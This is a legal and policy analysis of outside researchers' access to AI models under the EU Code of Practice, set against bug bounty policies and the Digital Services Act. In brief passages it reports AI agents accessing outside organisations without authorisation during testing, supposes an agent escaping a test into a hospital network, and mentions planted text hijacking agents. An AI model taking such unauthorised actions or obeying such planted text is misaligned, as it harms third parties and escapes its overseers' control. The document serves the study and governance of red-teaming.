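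Anthropic's bug bounty policy, updated in May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which researchers can report by email instead. Anthropic promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues had criticised very similar wording two years earlier because researchers cannot know in advance whether the company will consider them to be acting in good faith. Another policy, which Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports in May 2026, also excluded red-teaming and adversarial testing of models.

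Under the bounty policy, researchers may not disclose a flaw to anyone until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but sets no deadline. That may be acceptable for a bug bounty, but it would fall short as the disclosure procedure for evaluators under Measure 3.5 because it lacks that measure's limit of 30 business days.

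| | Measure 3.5 | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anthropic's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Probably only evaluators the company admitted | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who follows the rules, at companies that adopt it | Anyone who follows the policy |
| Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Included | Included | Included | Out of scope |
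| Account suspension | Forbidden as retaliation | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, with appeals | No express promise | No express promise |
| Who judges good faith | Nobody named | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic |
| Wait before publication | Up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases | An agreed period, usually 90 days | None specified | Until Anthropic confirms in writing |

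OpenAI encourages "responsible vulnerability research" on its disclosure page and leaves the detailed rules to its bug bounty. In 2024, after reading a draft of a proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's November 2025 vulnerability policy excludes jailbreaks and refers people to other channels. The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on topics such as biological risk, to which researchers can apply. The bounty pays for some AI-specific flaws, such as when text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's agent at least half the time.

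Someone who discovers a serious jailbreak may therefore struggle to work out where to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in their study of bug bounties, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, write that how AI vendors set up and communicate their disclosure policies is largely undocumented. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that its authors had to contact people they knew inside companies to get their findings noticed, which most researchers cannot do. The article also reports that Anthropic ran a closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear findings but an open one for cyber findings, and attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

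This confusion creates a problem for the fifth condition, because an evaluator can hardly follow a disclosure procedure that excludes the kind of flaw she has found. Signatories need a public procedure that covers model behavior and includes the 30-day limit. If a company has not published one, it would be unfair to hold that against the evaluator.

Companies give themselves more freedom to disclose flaws when they find them in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, for example, lists as one ground for disclosure that the software's owner has not acted with "appropriate diligence" after receiving notice. An evaluator whose report has gone unanswered for two months could reasonably ask for the same freedom to disclose.

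### Whether an evaluator could go to court

The Code alone probably does not let an evaluator enforce a company's promise not to retaliate. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code creates no legally binding obligations. The evaluator is also not a party to it. She can complain to the AI Office, which may consider a broken promise when it supervises the company, but a complaint would not necessarily restore her account or pay her legal costs.

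A researcher is in a much better position if her access agreement repeats the promise not to retaliate, because she can then sue for breach of contract. She should check whether the agreement covers suspension as well as lawsuits, whether it includes the 30-day limit, and which country's courts would hear a dispute. A clause that lets the company veto publication is a warning sign, because a court might enforce it even though suing her for ignoring it would be retaliation under the Code.

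Consumer law is a less promising route. Under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, a business can count as misleading consumers if it tells them it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm commitment in that code. Those rules protect people deciding what to buy, so a researcher with free access would have trouble using them.

The promise may be more useful as a defence. If a company sued an evaluator for bypassing its safeguards, she could argue that the company had publicly accepted this kind of testing and given her access for it. German courts, for example, can reject a claim that contradicts the claimant's earlier conduct in breach of good faith. Nobody appears to have tested this argument with the Code.

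### Where other laws apply

The company can only promise what it will do itself. Prosecutors, data protection authorities, private individuals and a cloud provider that hosts the model under its own terms can still act against an evaluator. The recitals confirm that other EU laws continue to apply alongside the chapter.

The company's permission helps an evaluator most with computer misuse law. Under the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, illegal access means intentionally getting past a security measure to access a system "without right". An evaluator the company has invited to test its model has a right to access it. An uninvited evaluator's position is less certain, because she may be allowed to use the chatbot but not to defeat its safeguards, and it is unclear whether a model's trained refusals count as a "security measure". The company's permission does not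 cover other people's systems, so if an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network, the evaluator could be investigated even if she did not intend it.

National laws differ. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's consent, provided they report the flaws promptly and publish only with the agreement of the national cybersecurity centre. This could help researchers to whom no company has granted access, but the law was written for flaws in computer systems and may not cover the finding that a model will explain how to make a poison.

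American law also matters because many of the largest providers are based in the United States. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies could sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or under copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. CyberScoop reports that the Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy applies to prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on harmful outputs.

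Trade secret law is most likely to restrict publication about model versions that ordinary customers cannot use. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive generally allows people to learn a secret by testing a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid duty not to, which an access agreement can create. Evaluators who want to publish extracts from a hidden chain of thought should therefore agree on this with the provider in advance, particularly since OpenAI's safety bounty treats outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning as a flaw. The directive also has exceptions for freedom of expression and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest, but evaluators might have to rely on them in court.

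The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever the company has promised. An evaluator who stores information about identifiable people needs a lawful basis and must keep that information secure. The second condition in Measure 3.5 mentions only "user data", but the GDPR also protects people who have never used the model, and the model's outputs may include memorised details about them.

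Some tests are illegal even if the model's provider agrees to them. The Code lists child sexual abuse material among the risks that signatories should consider, but in many countries it is a crime to create or possess such images, including realistic artificial ones. Longpre and colleagues noted that a company's safe harbour cannot remove criminal liability, and recommended that governments create safe harbours of their own where appropriate. Until governments do so, evaluators should leave these tests to bodies legally authorised to run them. Evaluators can still check whether a model refuses written requests, but only after taking legal advice, because a model that doesn't refuse may produce material that is illegal for them to possess.

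### Three difficult cases

Suppose an evaluator sends 5,000 harmful prompts overnight and an automated system closes her account. Her testing triggered the suspension, but "retaliation" suggests an intent to punish or deter her, which a mistaken automated flag lacks. The company's conduct after she complains matters more. Restoring the account the next morning corrects a mistake, but if the company learns who she is and still refuses without a good reason, this starts to look like retaliation. Whatever its motive, the company has then also stopped giving her the "adequate" access it promised. It can avoid most of these problems by marking evaluators' accounts in advance and giving them someone to call. The evaluator should also ask for lost testing time back, since three days is 15% of a 20-day test.

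In the next case, an evaluator is testing whether an AI agent follows malicious instructions when it shows her another customer's medical invoice. She did not look for it, so she has not broken the second condition. She should stop that test, tell nobody else what the invoice contains, and report the leak at once, partly because the company may have only 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority. Under the Code, she may collect what is necessary, perhaps a screenshot with the name blacked out. But Anthropic's bounty policy forbids researchers to retain any data they collect, and a company with a similar rule in its procedure for evaluators could say she had broken the fifth condition. She can avoid this dispute by asking the company to preserve the evidence and recording only the time, the prompt and the type of document.

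In the last case, an evaluator reported a flaw on 11 January and wants to publish on 23 February, the 31st business day. The company asks her to wait until April. If it gives no reason, or says only that the report would embarrass it, she can publish and keep her protection. If it shows that it needs the time to fix a flaw that would help people make weapons, the longer delay may be "exceptionally necessary", in which case she would fail the fifth condition by publishing the method.

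She must decide before anyone has ruled on the question. A sensible compromise is to publish on 23 February that the flaw exists, how she tested for it and how often it worked, and hold back the prompts until April. She should also send the full report to the AI Office. If the company then closed her account, it would have to explain why even the shortened version was too dangerous to publish.

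## Which companies and models are covered, and how the promise is enforced

An evaluator can rely on these protections only if the company whose model she tests has signed the Safety and Security chapter. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains Measure 3.5, so xAI has made evaluators the same promise as the other signatories.

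Most of these 22 companies probably have no obligations to evaluators currently, because the chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and few companies have built one.

Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

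A company that has a systemic-risk model but has not signed the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with those in the Code through a gap analysis. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. His firm represents AI providers, so he has seen how the office deals with them. The expectation he describes goes further than the Act, which accepts other adequate means of compliance.

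Meta could therefore tell the office that it learns enough from its own testers and a large bug bounty. If the office agreed, outside researchers would have no promise of access to Meta's models or of protection from retaliation by Meta.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory does not have to give evaluators access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The exemption applies separately to each systemic risk, so a signatory might have to give access to evaluators studying cyber risks but not to those studying biological risks. Where the exemption applies, it covers every version of the model, so the signatory does not have to provide free use of the public version either.

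The company first needs a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or the company has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. Signatories may assume this for their own models, and for any other model if they have everything they would need to assess it fully, including the weights.
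- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows an older model, such as one from 2024, to be a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code. This mostly helps companies that release small, cheap models, because the newest flagship models are far more capable than anything on sale in mid-2025.

The company then compares the new model with the reference, using three tests:

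1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor increase in capabilities that does not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

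The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference. It must also justify the exemption and its choice of reference in its Model Report.

### An example with five benchmarks

Suppose a company claims the exemption for cyber offence and runs five benchmarks of 200 tasks each.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
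| Finding known flaws in code | 62% | 61% |
| Writing exploits | 48% | 48% |
| Analysing compiled programs | 55% | 52% |
| Breaking weak encryption | 71% | 70% |
| Attacking a small network in many steps | 40% | 46% |

The new model passes on the first four benchmarks. On the fifth, it solves 92 tasks and the reference model solves 80. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points, so the company might argue that the models are equally capable.

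That argument should fail. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a very large improvement, and the safety margin means uncertainty counts against the exemption. Otherwise a company could get the exemption by running fewer tasks. Assuming independent attempts, if the company ran each task ten times and the gap stayed the same, the interval would shrink to between 3 and 9 points, and the improvement would be clear.

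The company could also call the improvement minor, although the new model solves 15% more tasks than the reference model and the benchmark measures something close to a real attack. That argument would be almost impossible to make if the company had set its next risk tier at 45%. The same six-point gain might not matter at all on a test of explaining old flaws to students.

The company must therefore give cyber evaluators access. It cannot avoid this by leaving out the fifth benchmark, because the test covers all "relevant at least state-of-the-art" benchmarks. It also cannot rely on low scores caused by refusals, because the Code's rules for model evaluations, which apply to these benchmarks, require it to bring out the model's full abilities.

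Equal scores also would not settle whether the exemption applies. In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical success rates, but the newer model's median run cost 61% less. There is no sign that OpenAI claimed the exemption with GPT-6 Astra as the reference, but if it had, the third test would have been a serious obstacle, because more people can afford a cheaper attack.

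### Whether small steps could add up

A company might release a new version every two months, each two points better than the last. After a year the model would be 12 points better, although no single step looked large.

This would work only if each exempted version could serve as the reference for the next. A new model can become a reference only by completing the full risk assessment. Appendix 2.2 refers to "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which suggests that an exempted model has not completed it. If so, the company would have to compare every version with the last model that completed the full assessment, and the sixth version would be 12 points above that model.

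A company could reply that the Code lets it skip some steps for exempted models, so it has still completed the process when it skips them. The wording allows this argument, but the argument fits badly with the Code's aim of assessing systemic risk.

The AI Office could spot such a series because it should receive a Model Report for each model. Outsiders would find it harder, since companies do not have to publish even a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model. A mistaken claim that a model qualifies could also remove other checks. Companies do not have to use outside evaluators before releasing a qualifying model, and they can skip the six-monthly report updates if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

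A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference or to treat the newer model as fully covered, which includes doing the assessment work it skipped. If the reference lost its status on 1 March, evaluators might have to wait until 1 September for access to the newer model, which the company could have replaced by then.

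If a serious incident involves the reference model, the company should re-examine the newer model within a reasonable time. The Code gives a serious incident involving a "similar model" as an example of a reason to update a Model Report, and its glossary counts reference models as similar.

### Internal, restricted, open-weight and withdrawn models

Measure 3.5 does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act does. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release.

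In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released to the public may still be covered. She points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's technical report. Recital 97 of the Act partly supports her, because it excuses purely internal use only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company needs to run its public chatbot might not meet the first condition. Even if Andrš is right, the company would owe duties to the AI Office but would not have to give outside evaluators access.

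Even a release limited to selected customers can place a model on the market. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. At that time, only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. If Anthropic supplied the model to even one business for use in the EU, the model had probably been placed on the EU market, whether or not the customer paid. If all the partners used it outside the EU, Measure 3.5 would not yet have applied.

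The Commission also lacked access to Mythos. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began. That would have let officials test the model, but it would not have given access to researchers who applied to Anthropic.

Evaluators can download an open-weight model without applying to anyone, and they can often remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning it. The company may still have to give them access to any helpful-only version it has not published, because point (3) of the access paragraph covers that version too. A copy that evaluators fine-tune themselves may not be an adequate replacement, because poor fine-tuning can make a model less capable.

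The promise of access ends when the company retires the model from the market. A company that removes a model from its chatbot but still sells it through an API has not retired it. Withdrawing a model only from the EU probably ends the promise, even if American customers can still use it. For open-weight models, the company can take down its own download page but not the copies that other people have made, so the risk could continue long after the promise ends.

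An evaluator who tested the model before its withdrawal should keep her protection from retaliation, because that promise covers the consequences of her testing and publication whether or not the model is still on sale.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

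The Commission can impose these fines for breaches of the Act but not of the Code, so it cannot fine a signatory merely for rejecting every evaluator who applies. It would have to show that the company had breached a legal duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks under Article 55. However, the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under codes of practice when it sets a fine, so a company's record with evaluators could affect the amount.

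Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that a company can be fined simply for refusing to answer a request for information. An incorrect or misleading answer can also lead to a fine. A company that turned away all evaluators might therefore face less legal risk than one that also turned them all away but falsely told the AI Office it had admitted some.

Under Article 92, the Commission can itself evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives them much stronger rights than evaluators have under Measure 3.5.

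| | Commission evaluation (Article 92) | Access after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The Commission | The company |
| Depth of access | Up to employee level or beyond, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Prompts, outputs and chains of thought, including for the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Logging by the company | The Commission can have it switched off where necessary | Allowed, to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
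| Evaluators' past ties | The Commission considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months | No rule |
| Publication | Experts have a duty of confidentiality | Evaluators can publish, usually after no more than 30 business days |
| If the company refuses access | The Commission can fine it | No direct fine |

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The company may object to an expert but cannot veto one. When the Commission demands access, it sets a deadline and can specify technical requirements such as minimum speed, which prevents a company from granting access but making the model too slow to test.

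The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it provisionally finds a breach and there is a risk of serious harm. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose the fine, and if the breach was continuous, the five years start when the breach ends.

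A rejected evaluator cannot start this process herself, but she can tell the AI Office what happened. Mätzler reports that the office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Her complaint would carry less formal weight than one from a company that builds products on the model. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a company complains, it must hear the company before closing them, a right that rejected evaluators do not have.

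Staffing may also limit what the office can pursue. Fewer than a third of its staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Even a large team would struggle to review every rejected application as well as Model Reports and serious incidents.

### Enforcement so far

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they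 monitor use after release. The Commission also asked how much access they give to external evaluators.

Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv reports that if a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the same day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases are the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both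 companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

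The companies' strongest defence may be the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeded, the Act would apply to more of companies' internal research, but the scope of Measure 3.5 would not change.

Officials have asked about evaluator access, but there has been no known fine, formal proceeding or Commission evaluation over it. Even those questions may have been mainly about the evaluators whom companies appoint before release.

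## Platform data access under the Digital Services Act compared with model access

The EU has already used the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, to fine a company for obstructing outside researchers. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from services that the Commission has designated as "very large", which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026, so researchers will soon be able to approach the same company under both the DSA and the Code's Measure 3.5.

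### Two routes to platform data

Article 40(4) covers data that a platform does not publish, such as records of which users its algorithm showed a post to. Only "vetted researchers" can get it. The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, approves them for one specific project and then sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to give them access. For many of the largest platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

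The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess what the platform does about them. "Systemic risk" means something different in the DSA than in the AI Act. The DSA's list includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

Under Article 40(8), researchers have to show that they:

- belong to a research organisation, which EU copyright law defines broadly enough to include universities and many non-profit institutes;
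- are independent of commercial interests;
- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data;
- need the data, for the period they ask for, and are not asking for more than the project justifies;
- will use the data only for the permitted purposes;
- will publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Under Article 40(5), a platform that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Under Article 40(6), the platform must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

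A platform cannot refuse access simply because it would rather keep the data to itself. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which details the access procedure, commercial considerations can justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal.

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly visible on the platform, such as public posts. Viewing posts one at a time is of little use to researchers who need them in bulk, so the platform must provide the data "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time. Researchers apply directly to the platform. They must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity, but need not belong to a research organisation or promise to publish.

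The two routes are meant for different questions. A researcher who wants to count posts about a vaccine can use Article 40(12), while one who wants to know whether the platform recommended those posts to teenagers needs Article 40(4). According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants for vetted status in Ireland must first check whether public data would be enough, and the regulator cannot request public data for them.

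### From application to data

Researchers could not realistically use Article 40(4) until the delegated act came into force on 29 October 2025. The act created an online portal for applications and set a deadline for each stage. The dates below are for a researcher who applies on 11 January 2027 and faces the longest possible delay at every step, not counting public holidays.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
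|---|---|---|
| The regulator refuses, or sends the platform a reasoned request | 80 working days | 3 May |
| The platform asks for changes | 15 days | 18 May |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days | 2 June |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 9 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 7 July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 1 September |

This adds up to about 33 weeks. It could take longer if the regulator extends the first deadline, for which it must give reasons. It could take much less time if the platform accepts the request as it stands or the regulator declines to take part in mediation. The platform pays for any mediation.

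Researchers often do not know what data a company holds, so platforms must publish a catalogue of it. Researchers may also request unlisted data. The European Commission gives examples of data in the delegated act: what individual users saw and clicked on, how the platform targets advertisements, the results of tests on new features, and records of content moderation.

The regulator also decides how researchers will get the data. The platform might send them a copy, or they might have to work in a secure environment that the data never leaves. The environment's operator must provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms may suggest an arrangement, but the regulator does not have to accept it. Google, for example, wants vetted researchers to use its own data room and requires them to accept its terms of service. If those terms limited standard analytical tools in a way that hindered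 the research, Google could enforce the limit only if the regulator had included it in the reasoned request.

One of the earliest applications shows how demanding the procedure is. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team consisted of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities. They wanted public posts that were hard to collect, and non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

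The application failed on five of seven points. The team had not adequately shown its commercial independence, its data security, its need for the data and time periods, or how it would publish results without exposing personal data. Its members worked full-time at universities, but the team had not proved that they were researchers because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The Dutch regulator's assessment turned out to be a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the whole procedure.

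Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the refusal, since they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal filing by the university, with help from its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. A team from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. One refusal from the first day of a new system is weak evidence of how regulators will treat better-prepared applicants. But the team did get a decision with reasons by a known deadline, while Measure 3.5 does not guarantee a rejected evaluator reasons or a deadline for the decision.

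### Applications and approvals

Demand looked high before the system opened. Of the 116 people who answered Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 planned to apply in the first year and expected to submit a total of 602 applications, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is 8% of the 602, more than halfway through the year. Most concerned social media, and the subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Some researchers may have been waiting for guidance, and others may have been put off by the paperwork.

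A Commission official said that none of them had received any data by then, but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Around June, the law firm Matheson still expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon.

A request for vetted access may have been approved since. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, was already using vetted access to study Google. This is plausible because AlgorithmWatch applied when the system opened, but they may have meant only that it had applied. Neither the Commission nor the national regulators have published totals for approvals and refusals that would settle the question.

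The record is poor for a right that the EU adopted in 2022. Outsiders can at least count the applications, which they cannot do under Measure 3.5.

### Enforcement of the public-data route

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and the obstruction of researchers. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically (scraping), and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fine covers all three breaches, so only part of it concerns researchers.

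X then had 90 working days to propose remedies for the archive and for researcher access. It promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit its own changes. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit.

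If X keeps to that timetable, researchers will have proper access in January 2027, about three years after the Commission opened its investigation. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge. A challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X still has to carry out the plan while the court considers the case.

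The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. The companies could reply before any final decision. The Commission's May 2026 summary of its enforcement on public data mentioned several open proceedings, binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress and the fine on X, but no decision against Meta or TikTok.

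Researchers have also complained about how platforms hand over the data. In a December 2025 submission to the Commission, Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, argued that researchers should be able to export public data to their own secure systems. It pointed out that YouTube already permits scraping under Google's researcher programme.

The same organisation has taken X to court in Germany. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give it public data about the German federal election that month. The court reversed its decision in May because it did not consider the matter urgent enough for an interim order, though it accepted that German courts could hear the claim. In February 2026, a higher Berlin court ordered X to provide data about the Hungarian election in April.

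In these cases, the claimant did not have to wait for the Commission, because Article 40(12) is part of an EU regulation, which people can normally rely on directly in national courts. An evaluator whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away has no comparable law to cite. Delays are still a problem even with such a law, since an election study loses much of its value if the data arrives after the vote.

### The two regimes side by side

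| | Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | Public data (Article 40(12)) | Model access (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers get | Internal records of a service and its use | Data visible on the service | The model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Who selects them | A national regulator | The platform, applying legal conditions | The company, applying its own criteria |
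| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU and assessing measures against them | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | Assessing systemic risk from the model |
| Affiliation | A research organisation | None required | None required |
| Price | No express rule | No express rule, though X has promised free access | Free |
| Grounds for refusal | The researcher fails a condition; the platform can only ask for changes | The researcher fails a condition | The company's criteria, an "adequate number" of evaluators already, or a similarly safe or safer model |
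| Time limit | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend | "Without undue delay" | None |
| Remedy | A challenge under national law | A complaint to regulators or a claim in court | A complaint to the AI Office |
| Publication | Compulsory and free of charge | Optional | Optional, usually after no more than 30 business days |
| Maximum fine for breach | 6% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover | No direct fine |

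The most important difference is who chooses the researchers. Article 40(4) takes that choice away from the platform, which has an interest in keeping out its critics, whereas Measure 3.5 leaves the choice with the AI company.

The DSA is stricter than the Code about who may apply. A rival company's test team could count as independent under the Code but would not meet the DSA's requirement of independence from commercial interests. A commercial evaluation firm with years of relevant experience would usually be ineligible under the DSA too, because it is not a research organisation. So would a freelance journalist, although she might qualify for public data. The Code allows all three if the model provider accepts them. A doctoral student at a public university is eligible under both, though her chances under the DSA may depend more on her university's legal department than on her technical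 skill.

The DSA also requires applicants to disclose their funding and declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. The Code rules out financial dependence on the company whose model is being tested, but it does not itself require researchers to disclose their funding. A laboratory that depends on grants from Google would have to disclose them to the regulator when applying for TikTok's data, but it could test an OpenAI model without disclosing them unless OpenAI's criteria required it.

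The duty to publish under Article 40(4) protects the public from researchers who withhold findings, perhaps to stay on good terms with the platform. Evaluators under Measure 3.5 may publish but do not have to. Compulsory publication would be harder to apply to model testing, where a full report might include a working method for defeating biological safeguards. Goanta and Iamnitchi see a milder version of this problem in platform research, where some data is too sensitive to share with peer reviewers.

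The Code is better than Article 40 of the Digital Services Act in some respects. It expressly makes access free, and evaluators can start without a reasoned request, a data protection assessment or a contract between universities. It also contains a promise not to retaliate, which Article 40 lacks. A willing company could admit an evaluator under Measure 3.5 in a week, which even a willing platform could not do under Article 40(4).

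### What each kind of access reveals

Platform data records what has already happened among real users, so it cannot show what a model would do if someone tried harder or if its safeguards were removed. Ordinary customers' records would not have revealed what GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Zero Energy tests with its cyber safeguards off. If a company's records contain no successful attempt to get help with a weapon, the model may be unable to help, nobody may have tried, or the filters may have missed the attempts that succeeded.

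Testing a model has the opposite weakness. An evaluator can measure how often the model gives bad answers to her questions, but not how often the public asks those questions.

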